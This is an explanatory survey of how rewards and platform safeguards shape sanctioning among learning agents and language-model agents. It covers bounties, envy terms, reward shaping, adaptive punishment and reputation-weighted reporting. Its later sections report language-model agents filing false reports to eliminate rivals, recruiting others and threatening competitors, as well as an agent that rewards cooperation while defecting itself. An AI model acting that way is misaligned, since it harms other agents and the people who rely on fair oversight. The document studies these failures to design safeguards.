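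The models learned mostly from their own violations. Their beliefs about the norm improved less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 moves that would have broken this rule go unsanctioned, but gave up the belief only after it was sanctioned itself.

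The newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait, so these results don't show whom the models would punish. But an enforcer with that false belief would have seen 173 violations where there were none. If its reward depended on the community's actual norm, as in the berry game, the first few penalties might have corrected it, whereas a reward based on its own judgment would have rewarded it for every mistake.

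Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm, but the training helped only a little. The model's success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from zero to 13.7%, and training on judgment alone left the rate at zero. Even after training, the model hardly revised its beliefs in response to what happened to others, the evidence an enforcer would mostly have to rely on.

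## Can a reward pay for deterrence without paying for harm?

An enforcement reward can teach agents whom to punish, but it also lets them gain when other agents break the rule. In the berry game, a punisher gained 15 points for each hit on a marked agent, while the group lost 20. The poison harmed only the agent that ate it, so a punisher lost nothing when another agent broke the rule and got a chance to earn 15 points. Punishers would earn nothing from enforcement if everyone complied, but with ten punished violations they would gain 150 points and the group would lose 200, before counting the poison.

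Agents in that game could do little to make others eat pink berries. But if a punisher can influence how often others break the rule, for example by withholding a warning, this kind of bounty rewards it for letting violations happen.

### How large can a bounty be?

In the public goods game, a violation also lowers the punisher's payoff, so a safe bounty is possible. Suppose player 4 free rides in the last round while the others contribute everything. Player 2 can spend 5 tokens on a fine, and the designer pays player 2 a bounty for fining a violator.

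| Bounty | Player 2's reward if player 4 contributes | If player 4 free rides and player 2 does nothing | If player 4 free rides and player 2 fines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 24 | 19 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| 9 | 32 | 24 | 28 |
| 15 | 32 | 24 | 34 |

A bounty above 5 tokens makes it worthwhile for player 2 to fine a violator. If the bounty is above 13, player 2 does better by fining a violator than by playing with a contributor, because the bounty more than covers the 5-token fee and the 8 tokens player 2 loses to free riding. Between those amounts, player 2 will enforce the norm but would still prefer that nobody broke it. The berry game has no such range, because another agent's violation doesn't reduce the punisher's reward.

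The range also shrinks if player 2 can choose the size of the fine. With a bounty of 10 for any fine on a violator, a five-point fine followed by four rounds of full cooperation earns player 2 29 + 128 = 157. A one-point fine is too small to change player 4's behaviour, so player 2 can impose it in all five rounds and earn 5 × 33 = 165. A flat bounty can therefore lead to too little punishment, because player 2 collects it for each violation it fines, however small the fine. The designer could pay only for fines large enough to deter. Paying by the point would be worse, because any rate above the fee would reward player 2 for taking as many points as it could.

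Trained agents have failed in a cruder way. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared several learning methods in the Coins game described earlier. One method gave agents a pseudo-reward for punishing in line with group consensus, and both agents ended up punishing every action, while neither learned to collect coins. Another method that rewarded punishing did worse than ordinary independent learners in three other games. Both methods were competitors to the one the paper proposes, and each result comes from five training runs, so a replication by another team would be useful.

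### Envy pays for harm

A designer might avoid bounties by making agents dislike earning less than others, since free riders usually come out ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained agents on a reward of this kind, adapted from economics:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *α*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − *β*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

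where *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward, *N* is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. The term with *α* is a simple model of envy, and the term with *β* a simple model of guilt. Their strongest results came with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. In grid games, where agents earn rewards at different times, they compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

In the public goods game, three full contributors have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. All three contributors have less than the free rider, so its losses reduce their envy. Suppose each contributor pays an equal share of the cost of fining it.

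| Points in total | Each contributor | Free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 44 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 29 |
| 7.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 20 |

A five-point penalty is enough to deter free riding, but the contributors still envy the free rider until the penalty reaches 7.5 points and everyone is equal. An eight-point penalty leaves the free rider behind. If it has the same reward function, it then envies the players who contributed everything, because the function doesn't account for how anyone got ahead.

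Whether envy leads to a fine depends on the price of fining. In this game, a contributor gains nothing by fining alone. Each token it spends cuts the free rider's lead over it by two tokens but puts it one token behind each of the other two contributors, so its total envy stays the same and it is a token poorer. For the same reason, the free rider would not fine back alone.

Fines were far more destructive in Hughes and colleagues' games, where each one took 1 point of reward from the punisher and 50 from the target. With five agents and *α* = 5, applying the formula once makes it worthwhile to fine any agent that is about four apples ahead, if the others are level with the punisher. That agent may have over-harvested or just found a good patch.

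Hughes and colleagues tested envy in Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back in a patch agents have stripped bare. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, but fines destroyed a large share of the proceeds. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, policing stopped working, which suggests that the fines helped because they immediately followed over-harvesting. In Cleanup, where agents have to remove waste before apples will grow, envy did not increase cooperation.

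Their theoretical explanation assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. One reason they give is that behaviour keeping an agent out of the enforcer's way may happen to be cooperative. If so, enforcement in Harvest was partly a by-product of agents' positions.

Another experiment shows more directly what behavior the envy term rewards. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one room had twice as many apples. The agent with fewer could press a button that removed all the other's uncollected apples. Agents without the envy term did not press it, since doing so gained them nothing, but envious agents did. The richer agent had broken no rule and had no way to respond, so neither enforcement nor deterrence can explain the harm.

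Guilt avoids this problem. In groups of five guilty agents playing Cleanup, two consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste without needing to be fined. But guilt restrains only the agents that have it. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents were easy to exploit, and that nearly the whole group had to be guilty for cooperation to last.

### Paying for something other than the target's loss

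None of the designs below rewards a punisher for doing extra harm. They differ in whether a violator still risks punishment in an announced last round, when a fine can't lead to later cooperation.

| Design | Term added to the agent's reward | Does it make a last-round fine worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | + fee, if the target violated the norm | No, but the fine costs nothing |
| Pay for compliance | + *κ* × increase in the target's next contribution | No |
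| Charge for excess harm | − *λ* × harm beyond what deterrence needs | No |
| Disapproval signal | + *b* for each signal sent to a violator | No, but it pays for a signal |
| Potential-based shaping | + *γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) | No |
| Learned incentives | − *α* × rewards given to others | No, and fines are unavailable |

The arguments about the first four designs rest on worked examples rather than on results from trained agents.

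A refund corresponds to the bounty of 5 in the earlier table. Player 2 is no worse off for fining, but it still loses 8 tokens when somebody free rides, so it does not profit from violations. A refund also removes the advantage that second-order free riders have over punishers. Before the last round, even a small chance of reforming the target makes the fine worthwhile. In the last round, player 2 earns 24 whether it fines or not, so training does not reward it for carrying out the threat.

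Refunds also remove the main restraint on an agent that already likes harm. If fining a violator costs nothing, even a weight of −0.01 on the violator's tokens makes the largest possible fine attractive. A rival could also wait for the leader to break a norm and then fine it for free. Dasgupta and Musolesi came close to testing a refund with two bounties, one smaller than the fee and one larger.

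Rewarding compliance targets the outcome that deterrence is meant to produce, so a harmless message earns as much as an equally effective fine. However, the designer must reward only changes that the punisher caused. Otherwise, the reward can encourage antisocial punishment. Suppose player 2 gets 8 tokens whenever a player it has fined contributes fully in the next round. It can then spend one token on fining player 1, who would have contributed fully anyway, and come out 7 tokens ahead.

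Rewarding the punisher for any increase in the target's contribution would prevent this, but a target that relapsed every other round would earn the punisher a new reward each time it resumed contributing. The designer could take the reward back after every relapse. Simulating what the target would have done without the fine, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did to measure a partner's gain, would be more accurate but requires a good model of the target.

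A charge for excess harm requires the benchmark of sufficient punishment described earlier. The retributive policy in that example gained a net 0.5 from each extra punishment point, which took three tokens from the violator. A charge of 0.2 for each token of harm above 15 would subtract 0.6 from its reward per extra point, so it would stop at five points. The charge has to apply to the group's combined fines, since three punishers who each stayed within the limit could take 45 tokens. If the designer underestimates what a violator gains or how often it escapes notice, the charge will keep fines too low to deter violations.

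Agents could also signal disapproval without taking anything from the target, much like the red crosses in NormGym. But a signal deters only if it lowers the target's reward directly or other agents act on it, for example by refusing to cooperate with the target. If the designer deducts something from the target's training reward for each signal, a learner will respond as it would to a fine, although no tokens leave the game. An agent could signal everyone to collect *b* as often as possible. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalize false signals, which requires the same record of violations that a bounty requires.

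### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can safely add a reward of the form

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the next one, *γ* is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that did not have this form.

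The berry game shows how the formula changes a bounty. Suppose the potential is 15 when nobody bears a mark and 0 when somebody does, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that clears the only mark gets 0.9 × 15 − 0 = 13.5 points. For every later step in which nobody bears a mark, it gets 0.9 × 15 − 15 = −1.5 points. Discounted back to the moment of the hit, these deductions add up to exactly 13.5. If somebody eats a pink berry, the agent loses 15 points at once, and the discounted deductions still total 13.5. The agent therefore gains nothing from a cycle of violations and punishments.

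Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the proof to games with several learners. Shaping changes an agent's total discounted reward by the same amount, −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does, so its best response to the others stays the same. The game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, also stay the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that a shaping reward that depends only on the states before and after a transition must have the potential-based form to guarantee unchanged equilibria in every game.

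The guarantee also limits what shaping can do for enforcement. Among strangers who care only about their own tokens, fining is nobody's best response, and potential-based shaping does not change that. *ARMS* (2026) notes that any change of rewards that preserves every agent's best responses also preserves the set of equilibria. To make agents enforce a norm where enforcement was not stable, a designer therefore has to change at least one agent's best responses and give up the guarantee.

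However, enforcement may already be stable, and learners may fail to find it. In the five-point example, the planner's fine cost 5 tokens and returned 32. *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* (2008) similarly argues that costly punishment can be rational for self-interested agents in social dilemmas. Shaping can make learners more likely to find such an equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small game without punishment. Two agents could take a safe reward of 9 or try to coordinate, which gave 10 if they chose the same action and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate in 72% of runs. With a potential that favoured coordination, they coordinated in every run. With a potential that favoured mismatched actions, they never coordinated, but they settled on the safe reward, which is also an equilibrium. Only a bonus that wasn't potential-based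 led them to mismatch consistently. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman had studied earlier in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), one shaped agent was enough to lead an unshaped partner to a better outcome.

Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. If a group can sustain a norm of punishing cooperators, it still can after shaping, and a poorly chosen potential may lead the group to learn that norm.

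### Learning what to pay others

Designers can also let agents learn which incentives to offer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network that decides how much reward to send to each of the others after seeing what they did. The others learn from the rewards they receive, and the group plays again. The giver then adjusts its network to maximise

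(its own game reward after the others have learned) − *α* × (rewards it gave them).

Agents that reward others during training share a problem with punishers, which is that a target may change its behaviour only many games later. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary learners with an added "give reward" action sometimes influenced each other, but unreliably. To address this, their own agents traced a payment's effect through the recipient's learning, and they came close to the best possible total in each game tested. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning, and the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner.

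These agents cannot give negative rewards, so they can neither punish nor directly lower anyone's payoff. But rewards may have to continue even while everyone complies, whereas a fine that deters does not have to be imposed. In a game where one agent had to pull a lever so that another could leave through a door, the lever-puller was still receiving rewards late in training.

The objective doesn't require the giver to cooperate, either. When an incentive-giving agent played the iterated prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

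If a designer allowed negative incentives, the objective would penalize an agent for the size of each fine it imposed and value the fine only for its effect on the agent's later income. This objective is close to the deterrer's utility, but it would also allow extortion, since an agent could profit from fining a cooperator until the cooperator gave up its apples.

### Scaling punishment to the offence

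In Tang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, a formula, rather than the agent's learned policy, sets who is fined and how much. Each fine reduces the punisher's own reward, and the punisher gets no bonus for it.

Each agent first trains a network to recognise harmful actions. Given what the agent sees and what the remaining players did, the network assigns a probability *σ* to each action the target could take. Training raises the probability of actions that reduce the agent's own reward, with a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. An action counts as defection if its probability exceeds 1/*A*, where *A* is the number of actions available. The fine then has the weight

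*w* = *σ*(action taken)/*σ*(most harmful action).

When an agent punishes, the target loses *w* × *δ* and the punisher loses *w* × *c*, where the designer sets *δ* and *c*. The agent punishes with probability *p*, which is 1 minus the share of earlier periods in which punishment failed to reduce the target's defections.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in a repeated public goods game and four grid games. In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives everyone 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4. In Stag Hunt, at least two agents have to hunt together to get a large shared reward. In Foraging, a few of the 12 agents can eat forbidden berries worth 4 points, but eating them permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1. The table gives the group's total reward, excluding fees and fines.

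| Game | Full method | *p* fixed at 1 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

The method did best overall among those compared, and it depends on recognising harmful actions. Adapting *p* made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. Against scripted players that always defected, it helped the agent gradually stop wasting money on fines. Lee and colleagues likewise found in simulations that fines could be 10–20% lower if punishers doubled them in mostly cooperative groups rather than in mostly defecting ones.

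But giving up on stubborn targets weakens the threat. If a target defects constantly, *p* falls to 0.1 after ten periods, even though the formula counts the first period as a success by default. A target that could foresee this might hold out until the fines stopped. The opponents in the experiments were scripted players and learners, and the learners shifted towards cooperation instead of holding out.

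The fines grew with the offence. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, the weight was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for contributing fully. But these weights are relative to the worst action available, and the designer sets the overall scale, *δ*. In the standard version, with five players, a free rider gained 0.4. Tang and colleagues set *δ* at 0.7, so four punishers fining at full weight would take 2.8, seven times the gain. In their tests, a *δ* of 0.3 also produced full cooperation. In Coins, by contrast, the fine was 1.1 for a gain of 1.

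Relative weights could also produce fines when nobody has done anything serious. If the network gave four nearly harmless actions probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the action at 0.26 would count as defection and receive the full fine. The method also has no separate representation of a norm, because it defines defection as whatever lowers the punisher's own reward. In these games, the actions that hurt the punisher mostly hurt the group too, but where agents compete for food, the formula could punish a neighbour for reaching an apple first.

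Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only in fairly simple environments and don't know how well it would combine with rewards for cooperation.

### What the agent learns to value

A reward that doesn't pay for harm can still produce an agent that values harm. If a designer pays player 2 only for player 4's later compliance, every five-point fine that earns the payment also takes 15 tokens from player 4. An agent that wants player 4 to lose tokens would earn as much in training as one that wants player 4 to comply, like the planner and the retributive policy described earlier.

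The designer could add some of the earlier tests to training, such as rounds in which a fine cannot change player 4's behaviour. An agent that valued player 4's loss would then earn less reward, but it might learn to withhold fines only in those rounds.

An envious reward function rewards agents for harm, but we can't infer from this what the agents learned to value. In the two-room experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained agents with a reward that made pressing a button worthwhile. Some may have learned only that pressing it was a good move in that room. Testing the trained agents in an unfamiliar game, with learning switched off, would show whether they also harmed richer players there.

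A charge for excess harm can likewise change an agent's behaviour without changing its preferences. The retributive agent would stop at five points because the charge would outweigh what it gains by going further, but it would still put a weight of −0.5 on violators' tokens. If it expected no charge, it would fine ten points again. An evaluator would therefore need to test it in games where it has learned that the charge doesn't apply.

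## How can a group stop agents from abusing the power to sanction?

Penalties for excess harm and misdirected punishment work through the training reward, so they affect only agents whose training the designer controls. A shared platform may host agents from many developers, including some that a developer trained badly or told to win by any means. The platform can't change those agents' objectives, but it can check their accusations, keep a record of the results and give less weight to agents that often accuse others falsely.

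### Reporting a rival

Ye and Steinhardt tested safeguards of this kind on language-model agents in three simulated environments. In one, agents advertise products and compete for the votes of simulated social media users. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, agents fish a lake whose stock regrows but collapses if overfished. Each environment has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent can report another for breaking a norm, at no cost to itself. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds, so a successful report is a severe punishment.

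Half the agents in each run were meant to misbehave. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt created these agents by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They fine-tuned the other half on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they used prompts to make agents misbehave. One prompt told agents to win at all costs, another hinted that they could use the rules to get rid of competitors, and a third explicitly told them to do so by filing reports.

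At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. Among the advertisers and chatbots, the agents fine-tuned on bad data filed a much larger share of false reports than the comparison agents did, and the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

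### Strategy or spite?

Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the abuse was strategic. An agent that wanted any other agent to lose would be expected to file false reports in the fishery too, where reporters also gave up nothing and removal hurt the target just as much. Advertisers all compete for the same votes, so an agent benefits from a rival's removal whether or not the rival broke a rule. In the fishery, an agent benefits mainly from the removal of those that overfish.

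The lake in the fishery starts with 3,000 fish, and each agent can take at most 100 per round. If 20 agents all take 100, only 1,000 fish are left after the first harvest, and the fishery collapses in the second. If 19 of them take 10 each, the twentieth can take 100 in every round and the lake will still hold more than 1,500 fish at the end. A selfish agent therefore has a strong reason to remove heavy harvesters and little reason to remove moderate ones.

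The share of violators can't explain why reports were more accurate in the fishery than among the chatbots. In a sample of transcripts, the language model that judged violations flagged 55% of agents in the fishery, 56% of the chatbots and 31% of the advertisers. An agent that picked its targets at random would therefore have been right about as often in the fishery as among the chatbots. Violations may have been easier to spot in the fishery, where agents saw everyone's catch.

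Among the advertisers, only agents fine-tuned on bad data explicitly wrote in their reasoning that reports were a way to eliminate competitors. The chatbots' prompt may have encouraged the same idea, because every agent was told in one sentence to consider both its leaderboard position and whether to report its last opponent.

Two results fit the strategic explanation less well. The rate of false reports stayed about the same when the number of competitors rose from 16 to 64, although removing one rival out of 63 should help less than removing one out of 15. The smaller benefit may still be enough for an agent that loses nothing by reporting. Agents prompted to win at all costs also filed so many false reports in the fishery that the population collapsed within three rounds. These reports look like general spite, but they could also be strategic, because their prompt described a zero-sum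 contest, in which removing any rival would help.

The chatbot environment would allow a better test of whether an agent reports opponents strategically or out of general spite. An opponent that usually loses provides easy wins, so a strategic agent should report only strong opponents, whereas a generally spiteful agent would report weak ones too.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. Four of them use a small, 0.6-billion-parameter language model to check whether the target's recent actions broke a norm.

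| Mechanism | When the platform removes the target | What happens to the reporter if the check finds no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | After any report | No check takes place |
| Checked | If the check confirms a violation | Nothing |
| Backfire | If the check confirms a violation | The platform removes it |
| RepVote | If reports carry enough weight to trigger a check, and it confirms a violation | Its later reports carry less weight |
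| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | Its later reports lose weight faster with each false report |

In the last two, the weight of a report is the reporter's reputation,

*ρ* = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *φ*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the check confirmed and *φ* is a penalty for the *f* reports that the check rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the platform runs a check once the score reaches 2/3. It then updates the reputations of all the agents that contributed and resets the score.

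RepVote uses symmetric updating, which gives true and false reports equal weight, so the penalty for *f* false reports is *φ* = *f*. An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones to keep its reputation up. A fixed asymmetric penalty, *φ* = *kf*, makes each false report count *k* times as much as a true one. EscRepVote increases the penalty with each false report, from *k* for the first to 2*k* for the second and so on, so the total is *φ* = *kf*(*f* + 1)/2.

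Suppose an agent has filed 20 valid and 20 false reports, and *k* is 3.

| Updating | Penalty *φ* | Reputation | Reports this agent needs to trigger a check alone | Valid reports that would restore its reputation to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 20 | 22/43 = 0.51 | 2 | 40 |
| Fixed asymmetric | 60 | 22/83 = 0.27 | 3 | 120 |
| Escalating | 630 | 22/653 = 0.03 | 20 | 1,260 |

An agent can report the same target only once per round, so under escalating updating, this agent could not trigger a check alone in a 15-round game.

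The formula treats lies, honest mistakes and the checker's own mistakes the same way. Suppose an honest agent files 100 accurate reports and the checker wrongly rejects ten. The agent's reputation would be 0.89 under symmetric updating but only 0.36 under escalating updating, well below a newcomer's. Ye and Steinhardt prove that escalating updating eventually drives reputation to zero for any constant share of rejected reports. They present this as a defence against dishonest agents, but it applies equally to honest ones. A platform that runs for longer than 15 rounds might need to let old mistakes expire.

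### What worked against which agents

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism removed over time. In the table, a score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than random removal, and higher scores are better. Each score is an average over eight runs.

| Environment and type of misbehaving agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
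|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising: fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising: told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising: given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising: told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots: fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots: told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
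| Chatbots: given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots: told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery: fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery: told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery: given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery: told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire, which removes false reporters, did best when agents had instructions to abuse reports, because those agents filed so many false reports that it removed them. But against fine-tuned chatbots it scored 0.72, which is worse than chance. Ye and Steinhardt point out that Backfire also removes good agents when they or the checker make an occasional mistake. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77, so it is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind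 of agents it will host.

Small differences in the table may be noise. In a separate test with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against fine-tuned advertisers, compared with 2.76 in the table.

The scores also depend on an imperfect judge. A more expensive model agreed with it on 81–89% of agents, and the judge missed a fifth to a quarter of the violators that model found. Some reports that counted as false may therefore have been accurate. The advertising norms don't mention reports, so an agent that posted honest ads but lied about its rivals could count as compliant, and removing it would count as an error.

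These results show how well the mechanisms filter reports, but not whether they deter false ones. Each round, agents saw a list of removed agents, but not who had reported whom or which reports had passed the check, so they couldn't learn that making false reports reduced their influence. They also couldn't retaliate against a particular accuser, as people sometimes do when they can fine someone who punished them.

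Filtering works even if an agent doesn't care about its reputation, because a platform can ignore an unreliable accuser without first training it to value anything. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that fines and reputational penalties may not deter agents that do not value money or standing, and that training agents to value their own resources could set them against the people they work for.

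Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified, that real agents won't divide neatly into good and bad, and that a sophisticated agent could try to fool the checker. Some agents already looked for other ways to abuse reporting. A few tried to recruit others to report a competitor, or threatened to report a competitor to get their way.

### Relying on what other agents say

Many systems have no central checker, so agents have to judge one another by what they hear. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested language-model agents that spread reputations through open-ended gossip, which, unlike a numerical rating, can include the circumstances of an act. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), each agent rates its own satisfaction with an interaction and then decides whether to gossip. An agent could be dissatisfied because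 it lost a fair contest, so negative gossip doesn't necessarily mean that its target did anything wrong.

*Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) suggests acting on a claim only after hearing it from several independent agents, and trusting agents less if their claims prove false. Suppose 16 dishonest agents each have a 10% chance of falsely accusing a given rival in a round. The chance of at least one accusation is 81%, but the chance of at least three is only 21%. The safeguard fails if the agents coordinate their accusations or if violations have few witnesses. In Ye and Steinhardt's chatbot environment, only the opponent sees an agent's answer, so three agents could never confirm the same violation.

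### A duty to punish

All these safeguards let an agent stay silent about violations. Under both reputation formulas, an agent that never reports anyone keeps its starting score of 2/3, while one that reports a real violation risks having its report wrongly rejected. Agents have even more reason to stay silent when they must spend tokens to sanction, as in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) explored a remedy he called a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a violation and fails to punish it.

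In his simulation, 20 agents repeatedly get the chance to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others sees the defection with the same probability *S*, which changes from one opportunity to the next. An agent that punishes a defector loses 2 points, and the defector loses 9. Under the metanorm, agents can also punish an agent that ignored a defection, and the punisher and target lose the same amounts as before. The remaining 18 agents each notice that the agent ignored the defection with probability *S*.

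If each agent punishes with probability *V*, an agent that ignores a defection loses an expected 9 × 18 × *S* × *V* = 162*SV* points. That exceeds the 2 points it would lose by punishing when *SV* is above about 0.012, so even a small chance of being caught makes punishing the better choice. (This leaves out the points lost by punishing other non-punishers.) Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations, and a norm of cooperation took hold every time.

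Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran longer simulations of the model, with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations each, and found that the norm usually collapsed. Once cooperation is established, agents defect only when they are unlikely to be seen, so failures to punish also go mostly unnoticed. Agents then become less willing to punish, and defection returns.

The result also depended heavily on the payoffs. Punishing a non-punisher takes points from both agents, and when Galan and Izquierdo divided both losses by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because agents still defected often enough for others to notice who failed to punish.

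Under a metanorm, fining an agent that cooperates but never punishes counts as antisocial punishment, even though the fine enforces a rule of the group.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) gave this rule to language-model agents that split restaurant bills and could each order a cheap or an expensive meal. Agents with a "moralist" strategy scolded anyone who ordered the expensive meal, anyone who failed to scold that person, and anyone who let such a failure pass. The paper reports that explicit punishment helped a cooperative norm emerge. The experiment can't show whether agents would abuse a duty to punish, because the prompts assigned the strategies and none of the strategies involved punishing an agent that had followed every rule.

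### Balancing the two errors

A duty to punish makes agents act on weaker evidence, and a penalty for false punishment makes them wait for stronger evidence. Suppose a bystander believes with probability *p* that player 4 free rode. Fining player 4 costs the bystander 5 tokens. The group charges it *M* tokens if it spares a violator and *F* if it fines an innocent player. If the bystander has no other stake in the outcome, it should fine player 4 when

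*pM* > 5 + (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > (5 + *F*)/(*M* + *F*).

With *M* = 20 and no penalty for false punishment (*F* = 0), the bystander needs to be only 25% sure before fining someone. If *F* is 40, it needs to be 75% sure. If *M* is 5 or less, the bystander should never fine anyone, however sure it is.

The right threshold depends on how much the group loses from each error. In the public goods game, a five-point fine destroys 20 tokens, so the group loses 20 when an innocent player is fined. If fining a free rider makes it contribute for the next four rounds, the group gains 48 tokens, so sparing it forgoes a net benefit of 28. The group does best if the bystander fines when it is more than 20/48, or about 42%, sure that the player is a free rider. With *M* at 20, an *F* of about 6 would produce that threshold.

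But a wrongly fined player may stop contributing. If it does so for four rounds, the group loses another 48 tokens, bringing the total loss from the error to 68. The threshold rises to about 71%, and *F* must be about 31. A group that can't tell how its members respond to unfair fines will have trouble choosing between these penalties.

A group also has to decide when staying out of a dispute counts as a failure to punish, and language models may predict punishment too often to judge this well. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people how observers would react to everyday norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. People expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22% of cases, and strangers to do nothing in 60%. The six language models tested predicted sanctions too often where people expected none. The models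 were predicting how people would behave, not choosing punishments, but a model with this bias could penalise bystanders for staying out when people would expect them to.

Ye and Steinhardt suggest a different duty, though they have not tested it. The platform could require each agent to review another agent, chosen at random, every few rounds. Finding no violation would still fulfil the duty, so the reviewer would not need to accuse anyone, and it could not choose to review its closest rival. They also propose small bonuses for accurate reports, but these would bring back the problem with bounties.
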